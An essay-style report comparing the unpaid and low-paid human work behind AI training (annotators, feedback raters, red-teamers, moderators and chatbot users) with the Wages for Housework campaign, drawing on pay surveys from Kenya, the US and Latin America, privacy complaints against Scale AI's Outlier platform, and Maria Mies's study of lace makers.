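Most researchers now expect developers to use a mixture of human and AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at a much lower price, but that bias and overconfidence in the AI judge can distort training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a large set of AI labels using a method that worked better than pooling them. On this evidence, developers still need some human judgment, but much less per model than in 2022. The total could still grow if they train more models on a wider range of tasks.

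### If each group stopped

The withdrawal test also works for paid work if the question becomes what the developer would lose if the workers stopped, and how soon. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of a complete stoppage, so the answers below are inferences from what each group does.

If annotators stopped drawing boxes round cyclists in images, self-driving cars already on the road would still recognise cyclists. Developers would have trouble with the next version, or with a new city that has unfamiliar road signs. Replacing the annotators would take some time. Yang's interviewees describe training before a task and a further period before they work quickly, which is why companies try to keep experienced people. For an ordinary labelling project, the delay would probably be weeks.

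A stoppage by feedback raters would do no damage on the first day, because the developer would still have its stored comparisons, its reward models and AI judges that cost far less than people. Its next model might be slightly worse at matters of taste, and the company would find this harder to notice without raters to compare the new model with the old one. The developer could have its own staff do the rating for a while. Raters have the weakest bargaining position of all the paid groups, at least those who do quick comparisons without tools.

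Developers would feel the loss of expert graders later, but for longer. AI systems could keep applying the graders' existing rubrics, but these become less useful as models improve, because a rubric for a task that every model can do gives the developer no information. Somebody then has to write harder tasks and decide what a good answer looks like, and a vendor can't quickly recruit a specialist in condensed matter physics. AI systems may learn to write such rubrics themselves, though the AI judge's failure on AI-written legal answers suggests that relying on them would be risky for now.

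How much a developer needs red-teamers depends on the timing of its releases. Between releases, automated attacks can repeat old tricks and try variations on them, so a developer could manage without people for months. Anthropic did without human experts in its chemical and biological tests of Claude Opus 5 because it had a more capable model to compare it with. A developer can't make that comparison for a model more capable than all earlier ones. If red-teamers stopped work just before such a release, the developer would have to delay it or release the model with less testing, while outside attackers carried on.

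Content moderators are in the position most like a housewife's, because new violent videos arrive every minute and the work has to be done again each day. If moderators stopped, a backlog would form within hours, and the social network would have to rely on filters alone, which would remove harmless posts, let harmful ones through, or both. The same would happen if safety reviewers stopped checking flagged conversations, although the developer could respond by making the chatbot refuse more requests, including some legitimate ones.

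If users stopped clicking thumbs-down, developers would lose a free source of complaints. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic may include feedback and bug reports in the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But a developer that trains on conversations can often tell from the user's next message that an answer was bad. Developers would lose more if users opted out of training, which takes a minute in the settings. Very large numbers of people would have to do it, though, and each would know that one person more or less makes no difference.

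### No machine that minds children

Half a century after Dalla Costa and James remarked that no machine minds children, parents still do most of this work without machines. The work has to be repeated every day, and however well a mother does it, it does not produce a machine that can look after the next baby.

Ratings accumulate, and developers can use old ones to reduce their need for new ones. A reward model predicts what a rater would say so that training can continue without one. Skywork AI's annotators supplied the examples from which AI judges learned to label the rest, and people's choices between advertisements allowed a small model to choose as they would. One of Yang's interviewees expected to "be replaced [by AI] eventually anyway" and took the work because somebody else would otherwise do it. Refusing alone would not have helped this worker, just as one housewife's strike goes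 unnoticed.

The contrast between housework and AI labour is only partial. Moderation has to be done every day, as childcare does, and developers will have reason to ask people about their preferences again as tastes change. Machines and paid services have also taken over some housework. But the campaigners could assume that employers would always need a new generation of workers, whereas raters cannot assume that developers will need them for the next generation of models.

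Even if AI feedback replaces most raters within a few years, their past work could still give them a claim on the companies whose models they helped to train. Few people would deny that they contributed. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), most of them researchers at Google, write in *Discipline and Label* that without countless human annotations the rise of AI "could not have happened". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on using human ratings to train models, thanks its contractors by name for data that was "essential for training the models".

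The campaign's argument gives some support to a claim to payment for finished work. An employer who hires a forty-year-old benefits from meals, lessons and care that somebody provided decades earlier. The campaigners counted that work among the things employers had never paid for, even though it was long finished. If they were right, AI developers who no longer need new ratings still owe whatever they owed for old ones.

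If a vendor paid a rater half of what the work should have earned, it still owes the other half, even if it never wants another rating. This is a claim for back pay, so its size depends on past wages and not on the developer's present profits. The usual reply is that a rater sold ratings at a price and has no further claim, just as a bricklayer who was paid for his work has no claim on the building's rent. That is true only if the price was fair. Users who gave feedback without pay have no past wage to correct, though most of them got the use of a chatbot in return.

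The withdrawal test can also be applied to past work by asking what a developer would have had to spend at the time to do without the raters. In early 2022 OpenAI had no tested substitute for its 40 contractors. By late 2023 Google's researchers could get similar results from AI labels for less than a tenth of the cost. The same rating was therefore probably worth more to a developer in 2022 than a year or two later, and early raters have a better case for payment.

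Workers have very little bargaining power when they claim payment for past work. Mothers who have raised one generation can still decline to have the next, which is the kind of withdrawal Fortunati described, but raters have nothing left to withhold once a developer has stored their judgments. They would have to rely on a court, a new law, or a contract they had signed while the developer still needed them.

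## How the work is hidden

Raters could more easily claim payment for past work if more people knew they had done it. Housewives had a different problem, because everybody knew that somebody cooked the dinner but hardly anyone called it work. Federici argued that capitalism had passed housework off as "a natural attribute of our female physique and personality", something women supposedly did because they were women and loved their families.

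Federici thought girls learned this at home, through at least twenty years of daily training from an unwaged mother. A wife who objected to the work looked like a nag, and people laughed at the quarrel in the kitchen. Women faced the same confusion in paid jobs. Federici asked whether a secretary who brings her boss coffee and chats with him about his marriage is doing her job or doing him a favour.

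Federici argues that a wage also hides unpaid work, because it makes the exchange between worker and employer look fair when the employer profits from work he hasn't paid for. But a postman doesn't think delivering letters is part of his nature, and he can switch to driving a cab. Federici expected the demand for a wage to make housework visible as work before anyone was paid.

This explanation should fit unpaid users better than anyone else behind AI systems, since few of them suspect that anyone might owe them a wage.

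### Feedback from users

Chatbot users produce several kinds of training data, often without noticing.

| What the user does | What the developer can get from it |
|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-down | A label that marks one answer as bad |
| Picks the better of two answers | A comparison of the kind a paid feedback rater makes |
| Corrects a mistake in the chat | A better answer for the model to imitate |
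| Carries on chatting | More text, and signs of whether the last answer helped |
| Solves a reCAPTCHA puzzle | A reading of a blurred word, or a label for a photograph |

Suppose a user asks for the time of the last train, gets the Sunday timetable by mistake, corrects the chatbot, and thanks it for its second attempt. The developer now has two answers to one question and good evidence about which is better. It can train a reward model on that pair just as it would on a paid rater's choice. User feedback is rougher evidence than a rater's choice, because a thumbs-down, for example, may mean that the answer was wrong, rude or too long, or that the chatbot rightly refused to help with something dangerous.

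The reCAPTCHA test, which Google runs to tell people from bots, leaves the user less choice. An early version showed two distorted words. The answer to one was already known, and the system used it to check that the visitor was human. The other came from a scanned page that software had failed to read, and the system accepted a reading once enough visitors had typed it. Casilli (2025) reports in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* that such answers improved text recognition for Google Books, image recognition for Google Images, and the self-driving cars of Waymo, Google's sister company. A visitor who marks objects in a street photograph is doing an annotator's job to reach a web page.

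### From the housewife to the user

Before chatbots were common, Laurel Ptak, a curator who taught at Parsons School of Design, replaced the word "housework" with "Facebook" in Federici's essay. Jung (2014) recounts in *Wages for Facebook* that Ptak was alarmed to find that 80 per cent of it still made perfect sense. She turned the result into a manifesto that begins "They say it's friendship. We say it's unwaged work." She first presented it at a conference in April 2013 and later showed it at a gallery in San Diego.

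Ptak cared less about money than about getting people to see their posts and likes as something a company profits from. She hoped they would then ask what power they had over that company. Much of the traffic to her website came from Facebook, and Menlo Park, where Facebook has its headquarters, ranked fourth among her visitors' cities.

Kylie Jarrett, an internet researcher, developed the comparison in a 2016 book on what she called the digital housewife. She argued that people who use social media stand in the same relation to capitalism as people who do housework. A birthday message gives a friend pleasure that nobody can sell, but it also gives the platform data and attention to sell. Jarrett noted that theorists seemed to discover this sort of exploitation only when it happened outside the home and to white middle-class men.

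But Jarrett insisted it was only an analogy. In an interview with Pencolé (2018), *Kylie Jarrett*, she said it would be "absurd, and probably offensive" to equate fiddling with social media with the physical and often degrading work of caring for people. Housework also involves coercion, sometimes violent, which using a platform does not. Ronald Day, an information scientist at Indiana University, makes the bolder claim that domestic labour is the historical foundation of digital labour as well as a useful parallel to it.

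Casilli, a sociologist, looks at the hidden parts of every job rather than at hidden jobs. He borrows the phrase "inconspicuous production" from the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman, who coined it in 1970 as a counterpart to "conspicuous consumption", Thorstein Veblen's term for spending that displays status. A lawyer's appearance before a judge is conspicuous, but the hours spent putting evidence into files are not. A crowd worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk does visible tasks that clients pay for, but also trains, looks for work and chases missing payments. Casilli thinks digital platforms increase the inconspicuous part by cutting paid jobs into fragments and by collecting data from activities that nobody regards as a job.

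Hidden work helps explain why forecasts of automation go wrong. Researchers often split an occupation into tasks, count the ones a computer could do, and treat the occupation as replaceable if the share is large enough. But they can count only tasks that somebody has described. Casilli also argues that the inconspicuous tasks are the hardest to automate, so AI will always need more human work. Later developments weaken that claim. His example, a 2020 discussion of GPT-3, involves the question of how many feet fit in a shoe, which today's chatbots answer easily. The evidence on AI feedback also shows that developers use much less human judgment per model than before.

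His concept also covers too much to show who has a claim to payment. In *Mission Impossible?*, Goodwin makes a similar complaint about Jarrett's later book *Digital Labor*, arguing that the term, when stretched to cover users as well as workers, has no meaning distinct from changes in work generally. Calling a lawyer's filing, a courier's bicycle repairs and a teenager's likes inconspicuous production doesn't explain why only some of these people are short of money.

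### Is it work if nobody minds?

Users get something in return for their data. The Nation's *Should Facebook Pay Its Users?* points out that Facebook couldn't offer its services free if it paid everyone who used them, and that people use it to sell couches and find tenants. The Society Pages, a sociology website, adds that social media users are consumers as well as producers and enjoy the benefits directly, whereas factory workers put up with unpleasant work for a wage.

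Ptak answered that people whose posts add to a company's value deserve a share of it. Casilli cites Dallas Smythe, a media theorist who argued in the 1970s that the audience of a commercial radio station works for the advertisers. On this view, it is misleading to call the programmes free, because listeners work in exchange for them. Supporters of wages for housework had met the same objection, that wives already got something in return because their husbands' pay fed them, and had rejected it. Receiving something in return does not show that no work was done.

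It matters how good the bargain is. A chatbot subscriber already pays for the service with money, so she can't also be giving her ratings in exchange for it. But a diner who tells the waiter that the soup is cold also gives the restaurant useful information, and nobody thinks it owes her a wage. One thumbs-down seems more like that complaint than like a day of cleaning. If 100 million people each spent one second a week on the button, they would together put in about 28,000 hours a week, as much as 700 full-time raters. The developer may gain a lot from this, even though each person would give up less than a minute a year.

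The second objection is that users can leave. The Nation's writer had quit Facebook, and so could easily imagine others doing the same. Ptak had no account either, but sympathised with people who felt they needed one. When friends found she wasn't on Facebook, they asked, "How do you live?" Jung, a freelance writer, described reviving a Twitter account after hearing that it was important to "brand yourself", but having only seventy-seven followers.

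Freelancers do face these pressures, but they are much weaker than the ones that kept a wife without savings in a marriage. People face almost no pressure to use feedback buttons, since they can use a chatbot for years without pressing one. They can also often opt out of training and keep using the service. The objection is weakest against reCAPTCHA, because a visitor who wants to pay a bill or book an appointment has to solve the puzzle or give up. Solving it is the closest any of these tasks comes to compulsory work, and people don't do it out of love or friendship.

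Jarrett responds to the point about leaving by arguing that people resist without quitting. They install ad blockers, give false information or cut back their use. She counts this as a withdrawal of labour and thinks it could reduce exploitation even if nobody recognises it as a labour dispute.

The third objection came from Ptak's audience at the 2013 conference, where a young woman protested that people weren't giving anything to Facebook but "donating to their social presence". She also asked whether Facebook could tell her what photographs to take if it paid her. Ptak's undergraduates sensed that something was wrong when the company put their photos in advertisements, but they would not call themselves workers, and Ptak said they reacted as if she had insulted their mothers.

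A follower of Federici could answer that housewives didn't think they were workers either. On its own, this answer would turn every denial into further evidence of deception, and no user could ever be right to say that she was simply talking to her friends. But Federici also had evidence that housewives felt the burden before the campaign gave them a name for it. They worked long hours, and most of them, she wrote, felt cheated once the wedding was over and they found themselves at a dirty sink. Ptak's students complained about their privacy and about a company using their faces to sell things, but not about being tired.

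The young woman's question about photographs was a better objection than it may have sounded, because a wage usually comes with a boss who can give instructions, and many users would rather post for nothing than be told what to post. Ptak would have said, following Federici, that she was proposing a political perspective and not "a lump of money". Jarrett read the manifesto in the same way and doubted that it had many followers. A group called Pay Me Facebook, partly inspired by Ptak, started an online campaign in January 2014, but its members soon concluded that they would have to move away from her original provocation, and they discussed cooperative social networks and a basic income instead.

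Federici's account of how work becomes hidden fits unpaid users, but most of them don't face the hardship that made it compelling. Paid data workers generally do face such hardship, but the account fits them less well.

### Contractors

An annotator, her family and her vendor all know that her work is a job, so no ideology of love hides it. Casilli mentions researchers who question the idea of invisible work by asking who fails to see it. The people who fail to see data work are mainly the customers who use the finished product and the politicians who might regulate the work.

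Secrecy agreements, in which workers promise not to tell outsiders about a project, are one reason the work stays hidden. Developers have ordinary reasons to want them, since instructions to raters reveal what a company is trying to teach its next model, and safety reviewers may have to read strangers' private messages. But a rater who has promised not to name a client can't put that client on her CV, ask a journalist to look into the project, or easily compare conditions with someone on another project. Nobody seems to have counted how many data workers sign such agreements.

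Scale AI, which supplied some of OpenAI's raters in 2022, is more secretive about some clients than others. In May 2026 it announced that the US Department of War had raised the ceiling on their agreement from $100 million to $500 million. But the Vienna privacy group noyb relied partly on an article in *Inc.* about a leaked Scale database when it listed Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic as customers.

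The chain of companies between workers and users also hides the work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, who lived in Brighton and was about to start a PhD in literature. In December 2024, wanting extra money, he saw an advertisement for training language models. It came from Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI. Scale AI sells the work to developers, which sell chatbots to the public. Someone reading a chatbot's reply sees only the developer's name, while workers often see only the name of the company at their end of the chain, as Yang's interviewees did.

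The person doing the work may not be the account holder. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training. One advertisement promised over $1,000 a week and showed a screenshot of a dashboard linked to an Outlier account. If someone buys such an account, the vendor has one person's name on file while another person does the rating, so even the company that pays may not know who is working for it.

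Developers also present the finished product as automatic. Casilli takes this point from Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, two sociologists who studied how organisations make work invisible. They observed in 1999 that a large computer system can shift tasks to people who are out of sight, so that the machine appears to do them. An online shop's recommendations seem to come from an algorithm, although people have checked the prices and removed the duplicates. Users of a social network don't see the tags that moderators attach to posts. Casilli says chatbot companies draw attention to the algorithm and the number of parameters, and neglect the people who supplied the data and the feedback.

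Some of this concealment is ordinary marketing. A bakery advertises its bread and not its cleaners, but customers still know that someone cleans the shop. Buyers of an AI system are much more likely to overlook the workers behind it, because the product's main appeal is that a machine does the thinking.

### The complaints about Outlier

The companies that pay the contractors can see their work. On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Scale's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, who write prompts and rank answers. That figure does not show how many of them Scale monitored.

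Each complaint concerns one worker. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that noyb sent two to Austria and one each to France, Italy and the Netherlands, because Scale has no main office in the European Union and so no single regulator there takes the lead. The published versions leave out the workers' names and addresses. They make three allegations:

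- Advertising and analytics tools tracked the workers on the site and sent details to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.
- The workers had to pass repeated face and identity checks by a firm called Persona.
- Scale did not answer workers who asked for a copy of their own data.

EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the Dutch worker recorded the site's network traffic on 22 May 2026 and found connections to trackers linked to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing. Researchers counted up to 19 trackers and said the records would allow somebody to replay a working session. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks a person is doing. Facebook's owner,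 Meta, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025 and is on noyb's list of Scale's customers, so a company that allegedly received data about the workers may also be buying their work.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", and no regulator has ruled on them. The company said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. The trade in accounts gives Scale a real reason to check who is doing the work, but it does not explain why an advertising network would need that information.

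*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reviews the published policies of Scale's Outlier platform. Under the privacy policy of March 2026, Scale may collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and may share personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. A separate notice from August covers a tool that takes a screenshot of a contributor's screen about once a minute on some projects. The screenshots can include other browser tabs and private notifications. Scale normally deletes them after seven days, but it can suspend an account or withhold payment after an automatic alert, in severe cases based on a single screenshot.

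Contributors switch this tool on themselves, and Scale says that refusing does not remove them from the platform, but those who refuse lose the paid sessions on any project that requires it. The notice also weakens Scale's public emphasis on consent, at least for screen monitoring, because there Scale relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require the worker's agreement. Trackers, face checks and screen pictures are separate systems, and a regulator could find one lawful and another unlawful.

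The secrecy is mostly one-sided. A company can know what is on a contributor's screen each minute, while the contributor may not know which developer wants the work. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist at DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb on the case, blames a "deliberate lack of transparency". *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) reports further accusations that Outlier attracts people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work. Housewives did not face comparable monitoring, because no employer wanted to watch them work.

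### What disclosure would change

Federici had to persuade housewives that they were workers, and some of the resistance came from women who did not want to identify with the role. The people behind noyb's complaints already know they are workers, and they object to the way a company watched them on the job. Their task is to tell others about the work, including people who use chatbots every day and have no particular reason to wonder who rated the answers.

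If every AI developer published the names of its vendors, the number of people in each role, the countries they lived in and the hours they worked, journalists and regulators could check the figures, including the head counts for feedback raters and safety reviewers that are now missing. Workers would know which developer to approach when a vendor failed to pay them. Raters on the same project could find each other more easily if developers also relaxed the secrecy agreements. Developers would not have to publish workers' names, and doing so could put moderators at risk from people whose posts they had removed. Some workers might like the credit, though, and OpenAI's researchers once thanked their contractors by name.

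Disclosure to users would probably change less. A developer could end the concealment by printing "your rating may train our models" beside the thumbs-down button, but most people would presumably click as often as before, since they lose so little by it.

The Outlier case shows that disclosure by itself can do little for paid workers. Scale's defence is that it has disclosed what it does. A contributor who reads the August notice learns that somebody may photograph her screen, but she can still only accept this or give up the session. If the regulators side with noyb, the workers may get copies of their data and Scale may get a fine, but the public would still not learn who trained which model.

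The London Wages for Housework campaign pressed governments to measure unpaid work. Many now run surveys that do so, but nearly all of the hours they record are still unpaid. Federici called visibility the "most indispensable condition" for starting a struggle, which is a weaker claim than saying it would win one.

Even an honest developer could publish only what its vendors knew. A worker using an account bought from a European would appear in the figures as European, under the seller's name.

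## What the workers are paid and who supports them at home

There don't seem to be any official statistics on data workers' pay, and they would have the same flaw if there were. Most of the evidence on pay in 2025 and 2026 comes from small surveys by unions, workers' associations and researchers, and some comes from job advertisements. Most data workers fall between the unpaid users and the few highly paid experts, and their pay can be judged by more than one standard.

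### Pay in Kenya

More than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama, its vendor in Nairobi. At the peak of the layoffs, two organisations surveyed data workers about their pay: WageIndicator, a foundation that compares pay across countries, and the Data Labelers Association, which has about 1,100 members in Kenya. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives preliminary results from 57 completed responses. Similar numbers of men and women responded. Their average age was about 27, and most had a bachelor's degree.

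| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings in the month before the survey, in Kenyan shillings (Ksh) | 21,850 | 26,107 |
| Earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs | 94% | 72% |
| Reached the living tariff | None | Two in ten |

The earnings figures cover only each worker's main platform or vendor, so anyone with a second job had a higher total income. No legal minimum wage covers the work, so the survey used the minimum for similar jobs, adjusted for hours. Women did better than men on that measure, although they took home 16 per cent less. Working hours probably explain most of this, because the monthly averages are not adjusted for hours and some men reported 229 paid hours in the month. A man who earns more by working much longer can still fall below an hourly minimum. But Joan Kinyua, the association's president, says that women sometimes earn far less than men for work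 of the same quality, and the survey is too small to rule that out.

The legal minimum is a poor standard for self-employed people because it is meant for workers whose employer pays for the workplace. WageIndicator's living tariff is a pay floor for self-employed workers that covers living costs and work costs such as insurance, internet access and power. No woman in the survey reached it, and some of the men who did had worked very long hours. Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice-president, pointed out that people assume a Kenyan can manage on $200 a month, roughly what the men earned, until they add up these costs.

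Nearly all the respondents were underpaid by the living tariff, though most were not by the legal standard. The living tariff seems the better standard for people who work from home on their own equipment. The survey is a weak basis for statements about Kenya as a whole because the respondents volunteered to take part, and the figure of two in ten men represents only five or six people.

### Effective hourly pay

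Monthly earnings don't show how long the work took. Effective hourly pay does:

effective hourly pay = (earnings − the worker's own costs) / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

The women in the Kenyan survey averaged 20 unpaid hours a month on work such as looking for tasks, dealing with clients, administration and training. Suppose that one of them earns the average of Ksh 21,850 for 160 paid hours a month, or about 37 hours a week. The 160 hours and the Ksh 2,000 for internet and power in the last row are assumptions.

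| What the sum includes | Calculation | Ksh an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours only | 21,850 / 160 | 137 |
| Paid and unpaid hours | 21,850 / 180 | 121 |
| Paid and unpaid hours, less internet and power | 19,850 / 180 | 110 |

In dollars, her pay falls from a little over $1 an hour to a little under. If she worked 45 paid hours a week, about 195 a month, the same earnings would come to Ksh 112 per paid hour, or Ksh 102 per hour with her unpaid hours included.

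Before costs, unpaid time cuts hourly pay by its share of all hours worked. In the Kenyan example, that share is 20 of 180 hours, or 11 per cent. Studies of online platforms have found larger shares. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who spent 22.7 hours a week on a platform, 7.8 of them unpaid, which cut their hourly rate by about a third. In 2023 TIME reported on a study of 250 workers on five platforms that AI companies commonly used. They spent 26.8 per cent of their time on unpaid tasks and earned an average of $2.15 an hour with that time included, which implies about $2.94 for each paid hour. Both studies are several years old and covered people on open platforms, who may spend more time looking for tasks than someone with regular work from a vendor.

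Many platforms pay a piece rate, meaning workers are paid for each finished task, however long it takes. Kanyugi had recently seen a platform offering $0.30 for 1,000 tasks. Someone who needed only two seconds for each would earn about 54 cents an hour, before counting any unpaid time. Workers in Venezuela had already reported the same rate in 2021.

### American data workers

Rates are much higher in the United States, but unpaid time is common there too. The fullest evidence is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the campaign group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July of that year and interviewed 15 of them. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year.

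Full-time employees earned a median of $21 an hour, contractors $20.50 and part-time employees $14.60. These rates do not account for unpaid time, and 56 per cent of contractors got no pay for training, compared with 10 per cent of full-time employees. American contractors also have no legal right to overtime pay or insurance against injury at work.

Two-thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent received pay for the time when no tasks were available. A worker on the median figures earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would cut hourly pay from $15 to $13.59, and eight would cut it to $11.76.

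A little unpaid waiting can push workers near the legal minimum wage below it. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results in Missouri for the vendor Telus, earned $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75. At that rate, someone paid for 29 hours a week would fall below the minimum after about half an hour of unpaid waiting. Of the 22 respondents who had worked out their own effective pay, 73 per cent thought it had dropped below the minimum wage for some period. The true share is probably lower, because people who suspect they are badly paid are more likely to do the calculation.

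More than half of the respondents got no pay for the tests that qualify them for a project, and a worker who passes can still receive no tasks. Time limits can also turn an hourly wage into something close to a piece rate. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a video for rule-breaking, even if the video lasted three hours, and being paid for only five minutes if the check took ten. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if it didn't.

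Respondents found the survey through social media and workers' networks, and the union had tested it on its own members first, so the survey may have attracted people with grievances. Other evidence suggests low pay is a wider problem. A 2025 study of online work platforms, covered in Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025), found that only 4 of 16 ensured workers earned the minimum wage.

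A quarter of the American respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Taxpayers were therefore paying part of the cost of keeping these workers fit to work.

### Advertised rates for experts

In October 2026, according to PYMNTS, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train AI models. They offered specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120. The attorneys' hourly rate is more than the average woman in the Kenyan survey earned in two months.

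But workers can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours they will get. The Pulitzer Center published an investigation of Mindrift, a platform that recruits people to train AI, based partly on the company's job postings between March and July 2025. Mindrift workers said they went weeks or even months after joining without a single task. Mindrift paid them for each task they completed accurately, so they earned nothing while they waited. Suppose a physicist on $170 an hour gets five hours of work in a month and spends another fifteen on tests, training and checking for tasks. Her effective pay is $42.50 an hour, which is still good money but only a quarter of the advertised rate.

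One biologist in the American survey said that the company had wanted specialists, but that people with doctorates ended up doing the same tasks as everybody else for the same pay.

Developers pay physicists more than annotators because physicists are harder to replace, but pay also depends on where a worker lives. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) reports that recordings of Spanish speakers from Spain can pay more than three times as much as recordings of speakers from Latin America, and that customers prefer European Spanish. Experts earning the advertised rates have no obvious complaint about underpayment, but an annotator in Bogotá does if she earns a third as much as someone in Madrid for the same kind of recording, unless the European accent is really worth that much more to the buyer.

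### The household behind the worker

The effective hourly rate leaves out the work that somebody does at home so that a data worker can sit at a computer. Julian Posada, who co-wrote the study of task instructions in Venezuela and Argentina, looked for this work in *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*. Posada interviewed 38 people, most of them in Venezuela, who labelled and checked data for three platforms, between February and August 2021.

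None of the workers lived alone. Their earnings usually made up most of the household's income, and the household in turn kept them able to work. Most of the people who did the cooking, cleaning and shopping were women who did not work for the platform. Wilmar labelled images, and his mother-in-law looked after the house from Monday to Friday, cooked all the meals and bathed the children. Eduardo bought the groceries on his days off and sometimes cooked lunch, while his wife, mother and aunt did most of the other housework.

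Women who did data work depended on other women too. Olivia, a former petroleum engineer, had done most of the chores in her father's house because she was the eldest daughter. When she caught malaria, her aunt took her in, nursed her for six months, and afterwards did most of the cooking and cleaning while Olivia worked online. In another family, both parents worked for the same platform on two computers, and three of their four children took over the work at midday while the parents made lunch.

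The formula for effective pay can include the labour that Dalla Costa thought factory bargaining left out. If the Kenyan worker's sister does 60 hours a month of cooking, washing and childcare that the worker would otherwise do, the Ksh 19,850 left after internet and power pays for 240 hours of the household's time, or Ksh 83 an hour. The calculation should count only hours that free the worker for paid tasks, because the family would need meals even if nobody labelled data.

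Neighbours and strangers also helped Posada's interviewees. In one neighbourhood each block had its own well, and the families chose someone to run the pump that filled the wells every morning. Online, workers shared Spanish guides to instructions that clients had written in English. Some private groups, which charged $3 to $5 a month, provided bots that announced new tasks, a few of which disappeared within seconds. Posada (2024) reports in *Deeply Embedded Wages* that the platforms paid in dollars or digital currency, and that workers lost part of their earnings in fees to the companies and local brokers who changed the money into Venezuelan bolívars.

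Venezuela in 2021 was an extreme case, with prices rising by more than 2,000 per cent in a year and a minimum wage below $20 a month. Workers elsewhere may depend less on their relatives, but some clearly depend on them. The American survey includes an AI trainer with a master's degree who moved in with her parents after an injury and a rater in Texas whose family helps with medical bills.

### Data workers with care duties

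Many data workers also do unpaid housework. An internet safety evaluator in Pennsylvania told the American researchers that she works while her daughter plays and naps, because the family can't afford childcare. Mushro describes a 34-year-old mother in Caracas who logs on at four in the morning because the tasks may be gone fifteen minutes later. She keeps checking for new tasks between caring for her child and her elderly mother.

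Mushro calls this a "triple burden" of unpaid care, economic insecurity and unreliable platform work. Her evidence is a survey of 30 Latin American annotators, conducted between May and August 2025. About seven in ten had two or more jobs, and half said they were paid for their work only sometimes or infrequently. The women's most common complaints were low pay and the lack of benefits, followed by irregular work and difficulty managing their time.

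Mushro's argument that care duties draw women into annotation is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. She doesn't compare men's and women's care duties, and several of the women did not report any discrimination at work. She reports that 68.8 per cent of respondents were women, which would be 20.6 people out of 30, so some respondents probably skipped the question. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a company that sells data work, which gave her access to workers and some inside knowledge of the business, but also an interest in how people see it.

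Better evidence comes from Brazil, where *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) found that data workers earned an average of $112 a month on platforms for about fifteen and a half hours a week, or roughly $1.67 an hour. Almost 40 per cent of the women relied on data work as their main source of income, compared with 24 per cent of the men. Women often logged on for many short sessions during business hours, while men usually worked for longer stretches after finishing another job.

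People who fit paid tasks around children and housework would be likely to work in short sessions spread through the day, as these women did, but the figures don't show what they did between sessions. The women also earned slightly more than the men, partly because they logged on more often. The Kenyan result was the opposite, so women don't always earn less from this work.

### The lace makers of Narsapur

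In the late 1970s the German sociologist Maria Mies went to Narsapur, a town in southern India, to study women who crocheted lace at home for export. This was an older kind of paid work that women fitted around a household. Mies published the study as *The Lace Makers of Narsapur* (1982). According to Zelleke, she belonged to the German affiliate of the Wages for Housework campaign.

The lace trade used a putting-out system, in which merchants send work out to people's homes and collect the finished goods. Mezzadri's *Maria Mies, 1931-2023* describes the merchants at the top, a web of contractors below them, and the women who crocheted the lace at the bottom. Men ran the system, and traders made fortunes selling the lace on the world market. The women earned very little because everybody regarded them as housewives and the lace as something they made in their free time.

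Mies called this "housewifization", which she defined as "a process by which women are socially defined as housewives" who live on a husband's income, whether or not they really do. In a lecture on her later work, *Patriarchy and accumulation on a world scale*, Mies (2007) explained that employers set these women's wages as if every worker had a breadwinner at home and needed only to supplement his income. But the poor families Mies studied in India could not live on one man's wage. They survived by combining several kinds of paid and unpaid work, and women's unpaid work made up the shortfall. Because families survived this way, employers had no reason to raise pay to a living wage.

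The idea of lace as a hobby has lasted. *Lace designers deserve better deal*, a *Hans India* article from decades later, reports that about 100,000 lace artisans around Narsapur, all women, depend on the work for their livelihood, but its next sentence says that they do it in their leisure time.

The lace maker resembles an annotator more closely than the unpaid housewife does. Lace makers and annotators both work at home for an export market, usually for a piece rate, at the end of a chain of intermediaries. Platforms also present data work as something for spare hours. Mindrift, for example, advertised a "part-time, remote, freelance project". That description fits the 55 per cent of American respondents who had at least one other job, but not the other 45 per cent or most of the households Posada studied.

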